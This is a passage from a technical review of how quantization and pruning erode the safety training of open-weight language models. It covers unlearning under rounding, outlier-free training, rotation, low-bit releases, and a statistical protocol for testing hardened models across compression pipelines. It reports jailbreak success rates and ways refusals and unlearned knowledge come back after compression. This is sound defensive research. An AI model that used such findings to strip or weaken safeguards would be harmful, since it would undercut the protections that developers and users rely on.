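The simulated 8-bit results are also hard to believe. Every method scored exactly zero on the facts it was meant to remove, even several that had failed to remove them and scored over 55% before quantization, so the simulation probably broke the model.

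Khan and Sohel's remedy trains the model to forget under simulated 4-bit rounding. It kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at about 4% in every format, but accuracy on the retained facts fell from about 52% to 4.5%. They conclude that no method can remove the targeted facts, preserve other knowledge and keep the removed facts from returning at 4 bits. But one run in an appendix, using the existing method SalUn, met all three of their targets. Its accuracy on the forgotten facts was 1.3% before rounding and 4.4% after, and its accuracy on the retained facts was 56.4%. Two other runs narrowly missed, so meeting all three targets looks possible but unreliable.

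### What carries over to refusal

One method that Zhang and colleagues tested was a kind of refusal training. On a benchmark about famous people, they trained a model to answer questions about the targeted people with "I do not know the answer." Correct answers fell from 76.4% to 25.7% after training, then rose to 47.3% after the model was quantized to 4 bits. On adversarial questions, they fell from 77.7% to 34.2%, then rose to 66.9%. The training had not removed the knowledge, and quantization undid much of the newly learned refusal.

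Most aligned models keep refusing harmful requests at 4 bits, so this result doesn't describe refusals in general. The likely reason is that developers train refusals of harmful requests at length and on many kinds of prompt, which should give most of them wide margins, while brief training on a few famous people probably leaves narrow ones. The geometry may differ too. Peng and colleagues found a broad safety basin around aligned models, whereas the forget loss that Wang and colleagues plotted curves sharply.

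Unlearning more closely resembles hardening, which is often a short extra round of training on a finished model. Rounding can almost entirely undo unlearning that worked at full precision, and the same could happen to hardening. A developer therefore needs to compare the compressed hardened model with the compressed original, as well as with its own full-precision version. Failure is less serious for refusal, however. An unlearned model that falls back towards its original regains the knowledge it was supposed to lose, whereas a hardened model that does so loses the extra protection but keeps whatever refusals the original would have had after compression.

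Some remedies transfer from unlearning to safety training more easily than others. Training with a small share of the weights rounded, or with zeroth-order steps at the end, needs only a loss, so a developer could substitute the loss on refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* already does something close to the second. Enlarging the update is riskier because in unlearning it damaged knowledge close to what the model was meant to forget. The equivalent damage in safety training would be over-refusal.

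A developer can also widen refusal's margin well beyond what full precision requires, but mostly can't do the same for unlearning. Unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the text, so pushing much past that point is an error, and any knowledge that leaks back shows up in the scores.

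## Can a model be trained to lose less in quantization, and does that protect its safety?

Wide refusal margins help a model tolerate rounding errors of a given size. A developer could instead train the whole model so that quantization disturbs it less. Most methods for doing this aim to preserve general ability at 4 bits, and researchers have seldom checked how they affect refusals.

### How one outlier coarsens the grid

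Adding a weight of 1.4 to the group of weights whose largest value was 0.14 increases the 4-bit step from 0.02 to 0.2, because the step is the largest value divided by 7.

| Original weight | Rounded without the outlier | Rounded with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | – | 1.4 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 0.053 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −0.031 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 0 |

The outlier is unchanged, but three of the four ordinary weights become zero and the fourth grows by 43%. Making the step ten times larger loses about as much precision as removing 3.3 bits.

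Separate steps for small blocks contain this damage in the weights, but a quantizer often uses a single step for all the thousands of activations at a token. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, describe how spiky such a list is by its crest factor κ, the largest absolute value divided by the typical size (the root mean square). The 4-bit step is then κ/7 times the typical size. With the usual rounding variance of Δ²/12, the error's power relative to the signal is

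$$\frac{\kappa^2}{12\times 7^2}=\frac{\kappa^2}{588}$$

If the activations follow a bell curve, the crest factor κ is a little under 4 and the rounding error has about 2.5% of the signal's power. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured average crest factors of 7.5 to 47 in five models. The average was 27 just before the narrowing matrix in Llama-3.2-3B's feed-forward blocks. At 27, the rounding step is almost four times the typical activation, so anything less than about twice the typical size rounds to zero. At that point in the models, 4-bit rounding set 93% to 98% of the values to zero.

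Deleting that many values affects a model differently from adding noise. At 6 bits, Gaussian noise of the same size as the quantization error did only about half as much damage to two models' ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. Hardening an outlier-heavy model with random activation noise would therefore probably leave it underprepared for quantization.

### Training without outliers

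Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, attribute outliers to parts of ordinary training that treat each channel separately. They made three changes:

- They replaced Adam, which rescales the update of every weight individually, with Muon, which transforms the update of a whole matrix.
- They gave each normalization layer a single learned scale instead of one per channel.
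- They added a matrix after the word embeddings to spread large values over many channels. A developer can merge it into the embeddings after training.

In models with 1.4 billion weights, these changes cut the activations' excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a bell curve, from 1,819 to 0.04. These are average scores on ten benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens, with the key–value cache left at 16 bits:

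| Weights and activations | Ordinary training with Adam | Outlier-safe training |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit and 16-bit | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| 4-bit and 8-bit | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| 4-bit and 4-bit | 26.5 | 37.9 |

The gain is large only when the activations are quantized to 4 bits. It would probably be small for weight-only formats such as Q4_K_M. This fits Geetika and colleagues' finding that AWQ did about as much damage to models trained with Muon as to models trained with AdamW.

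An older approach penalizes heavy tails directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) combined a penalty on the kurtosis of each layer's output with simulated rounding of the layer's input. With weights and activations at 4 bits, a one-billion-weight model trained this way was competitive with a 16-bit baseline.

Attention is another suspected source of outliers. A standard attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the text, so a head with nothing useful to attend to may produce extreme values that cancel its effect. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, improved a modified attention function meant to prevent this. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned term that lets a head attend to nothing, though OpenAI doesn't present it as a quantization measure. This explanation for outliers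 is disputed, since Park and colleagues' models still concentrated attention on a few tokens after the outliers were gone.

Developers have to make most of these choices before pretraining, so anyone who starts from someone else's base model can't make them. Park and colleagues' benchmarks measure general ability, not refusals.

### When rotation helps

Rotation reduces outliers in a model that is already trained. The quantizer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix that spreads each value over many positions, rounds the result, and compensates for the rotation later in the calculation. The usual choice, a Hadamard matrix, turns (1.4, 0, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7), which halves the largest value and keeps the sum of squares the same. Without rounding, the rotation wouldn't change the model's output. *QuaRot* (2024) used rotation to store weights, activations and the attention cache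 in 4 bits while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy on tasks without worked examples.

The same matrix turns (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) into (1.4, 0, 0, 0), so rotation can also create an outlier. *FlagRot* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens in real attention caches. The study split the cached keys of two models with 8 billion weights into pieces of 32 numbers. Rotation increased the error in about two thirds of the pieces in the flattest tenth, but in only about one in six of those in the spikiest tenth. The paper's method keeps whichever version of each piece gives the smaller estimated error in attention. At 2.5 bits per value, it cut the average divergence from the full-precision models' predictions by a third. The improvement in actual tasks was smaller. On a test with very long inputs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.7 at full precision, 62.3 with an ordinary 2-bit cache and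 65.2 with the new method.

Rotation can also fail when a layer has an unsupported width. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 10 of 42 popular open models have a layer whose width doesn't match the ready-made matrices in QuaRot's code. The usual workaround rotates the layer in separate blocks, which can leave outliers behind. In Qwen3-4B, the crest factor was 7.0 after block rotation and 3.9 after full-width rotation, a difference equivalent to nearly one bit at that layer. Using the full-width matrix cut the loss in trivia accuracy from 11.2 points to 6.0. Even complete rotation leaves the activations with a large variance, according to *OffQ* (2026), which converts the outliers into a shared offset for each group of values.

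Rotation is mostly up to whoever converts the model, though. The rotation before the narrowing matrix has to be applied every time the model runs, so a developer can't simply build it into the released weights. Two people who download and convert the same model may therefore get very different activation errors.

### Learning rates and averaged weights

A model can also lose less in quantization because it tolerates larger errors. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (ICLR 2026), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed six families of open models through pretraining, with models of up to 32 billion weights and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the relative rise in the loss on held-out text, called the quantization loss here.

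Earlier studies had concluded that models become harder to quantize as they are trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a stronger link with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, the quantization loss stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens and then rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. They reproduced the pattern in their own models with 160 million weights, and runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with similar quantization losses.

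Their experiments suggest several things a developer can change:

- Higher learning rates reduced the quantization loss. Models trained at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 performed similarly at full precision, but the second lost less at low bit widths.
- Averaging the weights from several points in a run with a constant learning rate gave worse full-precision models than lowering the rate did, but the averaged models matched or beat the others at 3 bits.
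- Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, though less than a higher learning rate.

The higher learning rates moved the quantized weights further from the originals, yet the models lost less in quantization because the loss rose more slowly around the original weights. A model can therefore quantize well because its loss is flat, even when the rounding error is large. But this loss is an average over ordinary text, and weight changes that barely affect it can still sharply change the refusal margin.

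Later training also changed SmolLM3's quantization loss. At 3 bits, a stage that taught general reasoning increased the loss, while supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization reduced it. The released model, a blend of 90% preference-optimized weights and 10% weights from the reasoning stage, had a lower quantization loss than either set of weights alone.

Such blends take almost no compute to make, but this one may have weakened safety training. It keeps only 90% of the change that fine-tuning and preference optimization made to the reasoning-stage weights, including whatever they taught the model about refusing. LoX, by contrast, enlarges the safety update. SmolLM3-3B is also the model whose attack success rate nearly doubled at 4 bits in Prasad and Pal's audit. That audit used AWQ, and the blending may have nothing to do with the weak refusals. Still, a developer who checked only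 the quantization loss would have considered the blend an improvement.

### Shipping the low-bit version

A developer can avoid much of the uncertainty by releasing its own compressed model. It can prepare that model with quantization-aware training, which computes with rounded weights but applies each update to an unrounded copy of them.

OpenAI went furthest with gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes post-training, which includes safety training, with most weights already in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. According to the *gpt-oss* documentation, all the evaluations used the same format, so the published safety results apply to the files people download. On a set of difficult, realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. It did better than OpenAI's hosted model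 o4-mini in nine of the 11 categories, matched it in one and did worse in one. Against known jailbreaks, it avoided unsafe output at least 98% of the time.

These results can't show whether training in MXFP4 protected the refusals, because there is no matching full-precision model to compare against. The same safety training might have worked equally well if the model had been trained in full precision and rounded afterwards.

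Other developers have published less about safety. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports all its benchmarks at 4 bits, after quantization-aware post-training, but includes no safety results. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announces versions trained for the Q4_0 format and for a mobile format that stores some parts of the model in 2 bits. The announcement, covered on 5 June in Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026), promises higher quality than ordinary quantization but doesn't mention refusals. That omission matters most for the mobile format, because audits of ordinary models often found safety losses at 2 bits.

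Google also publishes unrounded weights from this training for others to convert, as it did for its *Gemma 3 QAT* models. These are the closest thing to a hardened release, but the training prepares them for one rounding grid. If the developer trains and tests with a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is stored as 0.06. If someone then converts the tested file to a format with a step of 0.0175, the 0.06 becomes 0.0525. That is closer to the original value but 0.0075 away from the tested one, about as far as the first rounding moved the weight.

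Some people convert models that are already at 4 bits. NVIDIA made *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* by expanding Moonshot's 4-bit weights to 16 bits, then rounding both weights and activations to its own 4-bit format. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) noted that most examples of fine-tuning gpt-oss first converted it to 16 bits, and listed adjusting the model's safety alignment among the reasons to fine-tune. Someone converting a model can also round weights that the developer did not. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI did not train the attention and embedding weights in MXFP4. These are about 2% of the total, but attention layers may hold part of the refusal mechanism.

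Developers may eventually train entirely at low precision. *TetraJet-v2* uses a 4-bit format for the weights, activations and gradients of all linear layers, though training this way with almost no loss of quality remains difficult. The developer would have no higher-precision original to convert, so the model couldn't lose refusals in that step, but other people could still convert it to another format.

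### From smaller error to safer refusals

Under the noise model, reducing quantization error should protect refusals without any safety data. Halving the typical shift in the refusal margin would protect a refusal as much as doubling the margin. Smaller shifts would also protect the model's compliance with harmless requests, so there is no obvious reason for over-refusal to increase.

The difficulty is that developers choose these methods by their effect on ordinary text, and likelihood loss doesn't predict changes in refusal. Some of Kaya's results show how loose the connection is even within one model. These are the figures for replies that had already begun to comply, with the default 4-bit copy in the first row:

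| Qwen2.5-3B at about 4 bits | Likelihood lost per token | Change in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One step per 64 weights | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| One step per 32 weights | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Some weights at 6 bits | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 |

Smaller groups, which limit how many weights an outlier affects, reduced both the likelihood loss and the change in harmful replies. Storing some weights in 6 bits reduced the likelihood loss but increased the change in harmful replies. AWQ removed 44% of the likelihood loss but only 23% of the change in harmful replies. The default copy's figure for harmful replies is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so the copies may not differ in safety. Either way, a developer couldn't use the likelihood losses in the middle column to choose the safest copy.

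Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar problem with factual knowledge. With well-tuned 4-bit activations, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%. Within a model, perplexity still ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings correctly. The losses were mainly of obscure facts. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the answers that none of the other three models knew, and 6% to 9% of those that all three knew, except Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19% of the latter. Refusals of unusual requests might be similarly vulnerable, because safety training includes few examples of them, but the experiments didn't test them.

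The closest thing to a direct safety measurement is in *MixAT* (2025), which trains models on adversarial prompts and perturbed internal representations. In a model with 7 billion weights, this training cut the share of 240 harmful requests on which at least one of several attacks worked from 100% to 6.7%. In a side experiment, the researchers trained some models without 4-bit quantization and tested them both as trained and after 4-bit conversion. They were less robust than models kept in 4-bit form during adversarial training. This supports doing safety training in the format people will use, but the experiment didn't test whether a model with fewer outliers or a flatter loss keeps its refusals better.

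A smaller rounding step does not help against pruning. For quantization, the missing comparison would be fairly easy to run because Park and colleagues have published their code and pretrained checkpoints. Someone could give the same safety training to an outlier-free model and an ordinary one of the same size, convert both to 4-bit weights and activations, and count how many refusals each one loses.

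## How can a developer test a hardened model against compression it cannot foresee?

A developer who counts lost refusals after one conversion learns only about that conversion. Other people will convert the released weights with quantizers, settings and software that the developer didn't choose, some of which don't exist yet. The developer can sample the pipelines people use now, keep some of them out of training, and measure the refusal rate after each one precisely enough to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

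### A grid with some pipelines held back

A workable grid might have 20 compressed copies of each model. Two are 8-bit copies that serve as a baseline, one for each of two programs. The other 18 could divide like this:

| Family | May guide training and tuning | Saved for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding without sample text | Plain rounding, groups of 64 | NF4, MXFP4 |
| 4-bit rounding with sample text | GPTQ | AWQ |
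| GGUF | Q4_0, Q3_K_S | Q4_K_M, Q2_K |
| Weights and activations | W8A8 | W4A4 |
| Attention cache | – | 4-bit cache |
| Pruning | Magnitude, 20% | Magnitude, 50%; Wanda, 20% and 50% |
| Combinations | – | Wanda at 20%, then Q4_K_M; AWQ with a 4-bit cache |

(NF4 is a 4-bit format that spaces its 16 values to fit a bell curve.)

The final test needs different compression methods from those used in training, not just different settings of the same methods. Kaya's copy of Qwen2.5-3B with some weights at 6 bits shares most of its weights with the default 4-bit copy, and both continued harmful replies more often than the original model. Testing on one after training on the other would show little about how the model handles unfamiliar compression. A compression pipeline also stops being held out once it influences a design decision, as happened when *Aligned but Fragile* used quantization to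 help choose which layers to refine.

The test prompts also need to be separate from the development prompts. On a development set of 200 jailbreaks, Qwen3-4B seemed to become much more compliant when compressed to 4 bits. On 400 new jailbreaks, compliance rose by only 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Developers need to test pruning at several levels because results at a mild level may not predict results at a harsher one. According to *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, error typically builds up smoothly under quantization, but safety can change abruptly as pruning increases. Developers can also plot attack success against lost ability, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) does for deliberate removal of neurons. The paper trains models to rely less on any single refusal mechanism. The ordinary Llama-3-8B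 reached an attack success rate of 88% after losing 13% of its accuracy. The hardened version reached 78% after losing nearly 25%, so removing its refusals damaged the model more.

### The control, and luck in the rounding

The control is a copy of the model with the same amount of ordinary safety training and no hardening. Its training should otherwise match the hardened model's in everything that affects how far the weights move. In their ablations, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko kept the number of training samples, learning rate, optimizer and learning-rate schedule the same.

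Comparing one hardened model with one control is not enough, however many prompts they answer, because each compressed copy has its own rounding error, and some errors happen to do more damage than others. The six random copies of Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study varied with a standard deviation of about 5 points, whereas the limited number of prompts would explain only about 2. If compressed copies of the hardened model and of the control each vary this much, detecting a true 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 16 copies of each.

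The grid provides some of these copies, because different formats introduce different errors. The developer can get more by repeating the training and by converting several checkpoints from the end of each run, which takes almost no extra compute. The developer should then make the comparison separately for each format, since a 2-bit copy is usually worse than a 4-bit one regardless of random variation.

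### What to send the models

- **Plain harmful requests.** Kaya used 562 from a standard collection. Strongly aligned models refuse almost all of these, so they mostly catch severe damage.
- **Jailbreaks.** These should be new to the developer as well as to the model.
- **Forced starts.** Every copy has to continue exactly the same tokens. The choice of opening matters: the rise in harmful replies from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points after openings written by a copy without refusals, and 4.3 after "Sure, here is".
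- **Harmless requests.** These should include some that merely sound dangerous and some written like jailbreaks, because the two can disagree. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused 5.7 points more of the second kind and no more of the first.
- **Ordinary ability.** This catches copies that look safe because they are broken. The developer should fix the rule for excluding such copies in advance and report how many it removed.

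### How many prompts

The original and the compressed copy should answer the same prompts. Suppose that, out of *n* prompts, *b* change from safe to harmful and *c* change from harmful to safe. Then

$$\text{shift}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad D=\frac{b+c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

*D* is the churn, the share of labels that change in either direction. If 10% of labels change, the standard error on 300 prompts is √(0.1/300), or about 1.8 points. Chance alone would then often produce shifts of up to 3.6 points. *Aligned but Fragile* used 300 prompts, and most of the gains from its refinement step were smaller than that.

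To detect a true shift *d*, a developer needs roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{D}{d^2}=7.85\,\frac{D}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. With 10% churn, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 310 prompts, and detecting a 2-point shift takes about 1,960.

On 310 prompts, 10% churn means 31 changed labels. A 5-point shift would typically appear as 23 labels changing from safe to harmful and 8 from harmful to safe. Under McNemar's test, the usual test for paired data, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely.

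Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If each model answered different prompts and about 20% of replies were harmful, detecting the same 5-point shift would take about 1,000 prompts per model.

Comparing the hardened model's shift with the control's takes more prompts, because both shifts are uncertain. If those uncertainties are independent, the number needed doubles to about 630. Testing many formats also makes false alarms more likely. With 18 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one is 60%. The Holm correction, which Kaya used, sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value, here 0.05/18, and relaxes it step by step for the others. Detecting a 5-point shift at the strictest threshold takes nearly 600 prompts.

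Standard collections of harmless requests are small by this measure. XSTest has 250 such requests, enough to detect a change of about 5.6 points at 10% churn, so a test that uses it could easily miss a 3-point rise in over-refusal.

### Changes that have nothing to do with quantization

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured how much of an apparent quantization effect comes from other sources. It covers two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that pick one answer from a fixed list. The table shows how many of 2,400 answers changed. Batch size is the number of requests a program processes together.

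| What changed | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| vLLM restarted, 4-bit NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, same 16-bit weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size raised from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 16-bit to Q8_0, both in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to Q4_K_M, both in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit NVFP4, both in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

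The 4-bit effects are far larger than the other sources of variation, but the Q8_0 effects are only about as large as the changes caused by restarting the 4-bit copy in vLLM. One repeat may not be enough to measure that noise. The third run of the larger model's NVFP4 copy differed from the second on 4 answers and from the first on 22.

The paper recommends comparing each compressed copy with the 16-bit model in the same program, repeating the compressed copy across restarts, and recording which low-level code ran. One library silently chose between versions of a layer based on the installed packages, which alone changed 10 and 14 answers. The paper also recommends reporting both how many answers improve and how many get worse. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the larger model's Q4_K_M copy changed 1,000 answers. Its accuracy changed by a net six questions, but 436 answers got worse.

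These models don't write replies. Refusals may be noisier in models that do, because an early difference can change the whole answer. In Kaya's study, moving the 16-bit models to llama.cpp shifted their rates by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, but neither shift was statistically significant. A 2.5-point shift is still large enough to confuse a comparison between a 4-bit copy run in one program and the original run in another.

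The 8-bit copies serve as a check on the whole procedure. If one of them shows a large shift, the developer should suspect the software, the judge or the prompts before compression. The 8-bit copies also provide the churn for the sample-size formula. In Kaya's forced-start tests, roughly twice as many labels changed at 4 bits as at 8, so a developer can run the 8-bit copy first and double its churn. At 18% churn, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 560 prompts. The 8-bit copy can also shift slightly. The Q8_0 copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 2.8 percentage points less often than the original, though the difference was not statistically significant after the Holm correction.

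### When the judge is wrong

A judge with the same error rates on both copies makes a real shift look smaller. If it flags a fraction *s* of harmful replies and a fraction *f* of safe ones, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by *s* − *f*. Kaya's comparison with human labels implies that the judge caught about half of Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe ones, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as fewer than 5.

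Judging errors that differ between copies are worse than errors common to all of them, because they can create an apparent shift in the results. A compressed copy may write more rambling replies that hit the length limit, and the judge's labels differed from human labels on 27.9% of cut-off replies, compared with 12.9% of complete ones. Allowing longer replies and labeling incoherent text separately both help.

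A developer with time for more hand labels should spend it on pairs where the judge called both replies safe, because labels there reduce the uncertainty most. Kaya labelled every pair of replies where the judge's two labels differed, plus 25 random pairs from each group where they agreed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge had called both replies safe on about 393 of the 562 prompts, so each of the 25 pairs sampled from that group represented about 16. Each extra harmful reply from the 4-bit copy that the human labels showed there raised the estimated shift by 2.8 points. This largely explains why the human estimate of 19.4 points had an interval from 6 to 33.

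### Showing that nothing much changed

A non-significant result doesn't show that compression did little harm to a hardened model, because a test with 50 prompts would find nothing significant in most models. In an equivalence test, the developer sets a margin in advance and passes a compressed copy only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside it. Kaya used a margin of ±5 points.

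With 300 prompts and 10% churn, that interval extends 3 points to either side, so a copy passes only if its measured shift is below 2 points. A copy with no true shift would pass about 73% of the time. If none of the 18 copies had a true shift and their results were independent, each would need about 690 prompts for all of them to pass with 80% probability. The Holm correction is unnecessary when every copy must pass, because extra tests only make passing harder.

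Testing three hardened models and three controls across the grid, with 700 prompts each for plain requests, jailbreaks, forced starts and harmless requests, would produce about 350,000 replies. Prasad and Pal judged about 322,000 in their audit, so a company that trains its own models could afford the test.

A five-point margin is too generous for a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, since it would allow that rate to rise to 6%. Such models usually have fewer labels change, and if only 2% change, about 430 prompts are enough to test a 2-point margin.

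### What each hardening method has faced

Published tests of hardening fall well short of this protocol. A dash means that no such test appears to have been published.

| Method | Real quantization | Real pruning | Artificial noise | Deliberate removal | Held-out pipelines | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShaPO | – | – | – | – | – | 2.8–8 |
| Zeroth-order refinement | W4A16, W4A4 | – | Weights, activations | – | – | 7–8 |
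| GO | – | – | Weights, ordinary text only | – | – | 0.13 |
| QuadA | Only before hardening | – | Activations | – | – | Up to at least 32 |
| Mask2Shield | – | Random neurons only | – | Neurons | – | 1–14 |
| Addition by Subtraction | – | – | – | Neurons | – | 2–8 |
| DSA | – | – | – | Neurons, refusal direction | – | 3–14 |
| Recovery examples | – | – | – | Fine-tuning | – | 7 |
| Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise, TAR, LoX, ART | – | – | – | Fine-tuning; other edits for some | – | 1–8 |
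| Unlearning with the landscape method | 4-bit, knowledge only | – | – | – | GPTQ, AWQ | 7 |
| Outlier-safe pretraining | 4-bit, ability only | – | – | – | – | 1.4 |

No method has been tested under ordinary magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT pruning. The neuron-removal results don't test ordinary pruning, because Xie and colleagues and Ying and colleagues chose which neurons to remove by their importance to refusal. Only zeroth-order refinement has been fully tested for refusals under real quantization, although a side experiment in *MixAT* compared adversarially trained models before and after 4-bit conversion. The landscape method is the only one with results on quantizers that its training did not imitate, and those results concern text the model was trained to forget.

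### What developers report and what guidance asks for

Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded model families and found none whose documentation mentioned training to resist tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) noted that Meta said it had evaluated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but had not published the methods or results, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model.

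Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Three quarters had fields about safety, but many of these contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't say what the developer had tested or when safety degrades. More popular models were no better documented. Chae and colleagues propose clearer use policies and licences, and a standard safety card describing which earlier models and data shaped the model, how its developer aligned it, and how it behaved under realistic misuse. They also warn that safety disclosures can become detached from derivative models, which include compressed copies.

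*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026), co-written by a company that releases open weights, explicitly calls for compression tests. It says that worst-case analysis before release must cover everything a downstream user could do to the safeguards, including pruning, quantization, fine-tuning, model editing and merging. It also asks developers to retest after a material change in training data or post-training methods, which would include a hardening run. It doesn't specify which formats to test, how many prompts to use or what rise in harmful answers is acceptable. Because it treats compression as a kind of tampering, it also doesn't distinguish attackers from people who compress a model without meaning to weaken its safeguards.

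The framework recommends gradual or restricted access for a middle category of models that are too risky for immediate full release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Z.AI gave vetted security partners early access to its GLM-5.3 and published the weights only after safety evaluations. During a period like that, a developer could also ask the people who usually convert its models to make their copies early, so that it can test the actual files.

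### What a passed test can promise

If a model passes the grid, the developer can make only a limited claim, such as that good-faith conversion to these 18 formats raised harmful answers by less than five points. The result is almost no evidence of how the model will hold up against attackers, who choose their change after seeing the model and aren't restricted to standard formats. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because a more capable team can strip the safeguards once and upload the result. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of such attacks computationally prohibitive.

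Testing a finite grid of compression pipelines can't guarantee that a model will stay safe, even if everyone who converts it is honest. If a developer drew 12 pipelines at random from those in use and all passed, up to 22% of the pipelines in use could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 pipelines without a failure. The uncertainty is larger for a hand-picked grid because it isn't a random sample. The developer could get closer to a random sample by drawing from the converted files that people uploaded for its previous model, weighted by downloads.

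A developer can't test a model against compression formats that don't exist yet. A new format rounds the same weights to different values, so good results on the compressed copies that were tested don't strictly limit how much the new rounding errors could change the model's behavior. A guarantee would have to cover every combination of rounding errors a quantizer could make, including the worst, which can shift a refusal margin tens of thousands of times as far as a typical one.

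The developer can, however, publish the test along with the weights: the prompts, the judge, the original model's replies and the expected churn at 8 bits. Kaya advises practitioners to test each copy against its original. With these materials, someone converting the model could do that without safety expertise, even for a format the developer had never heard of.
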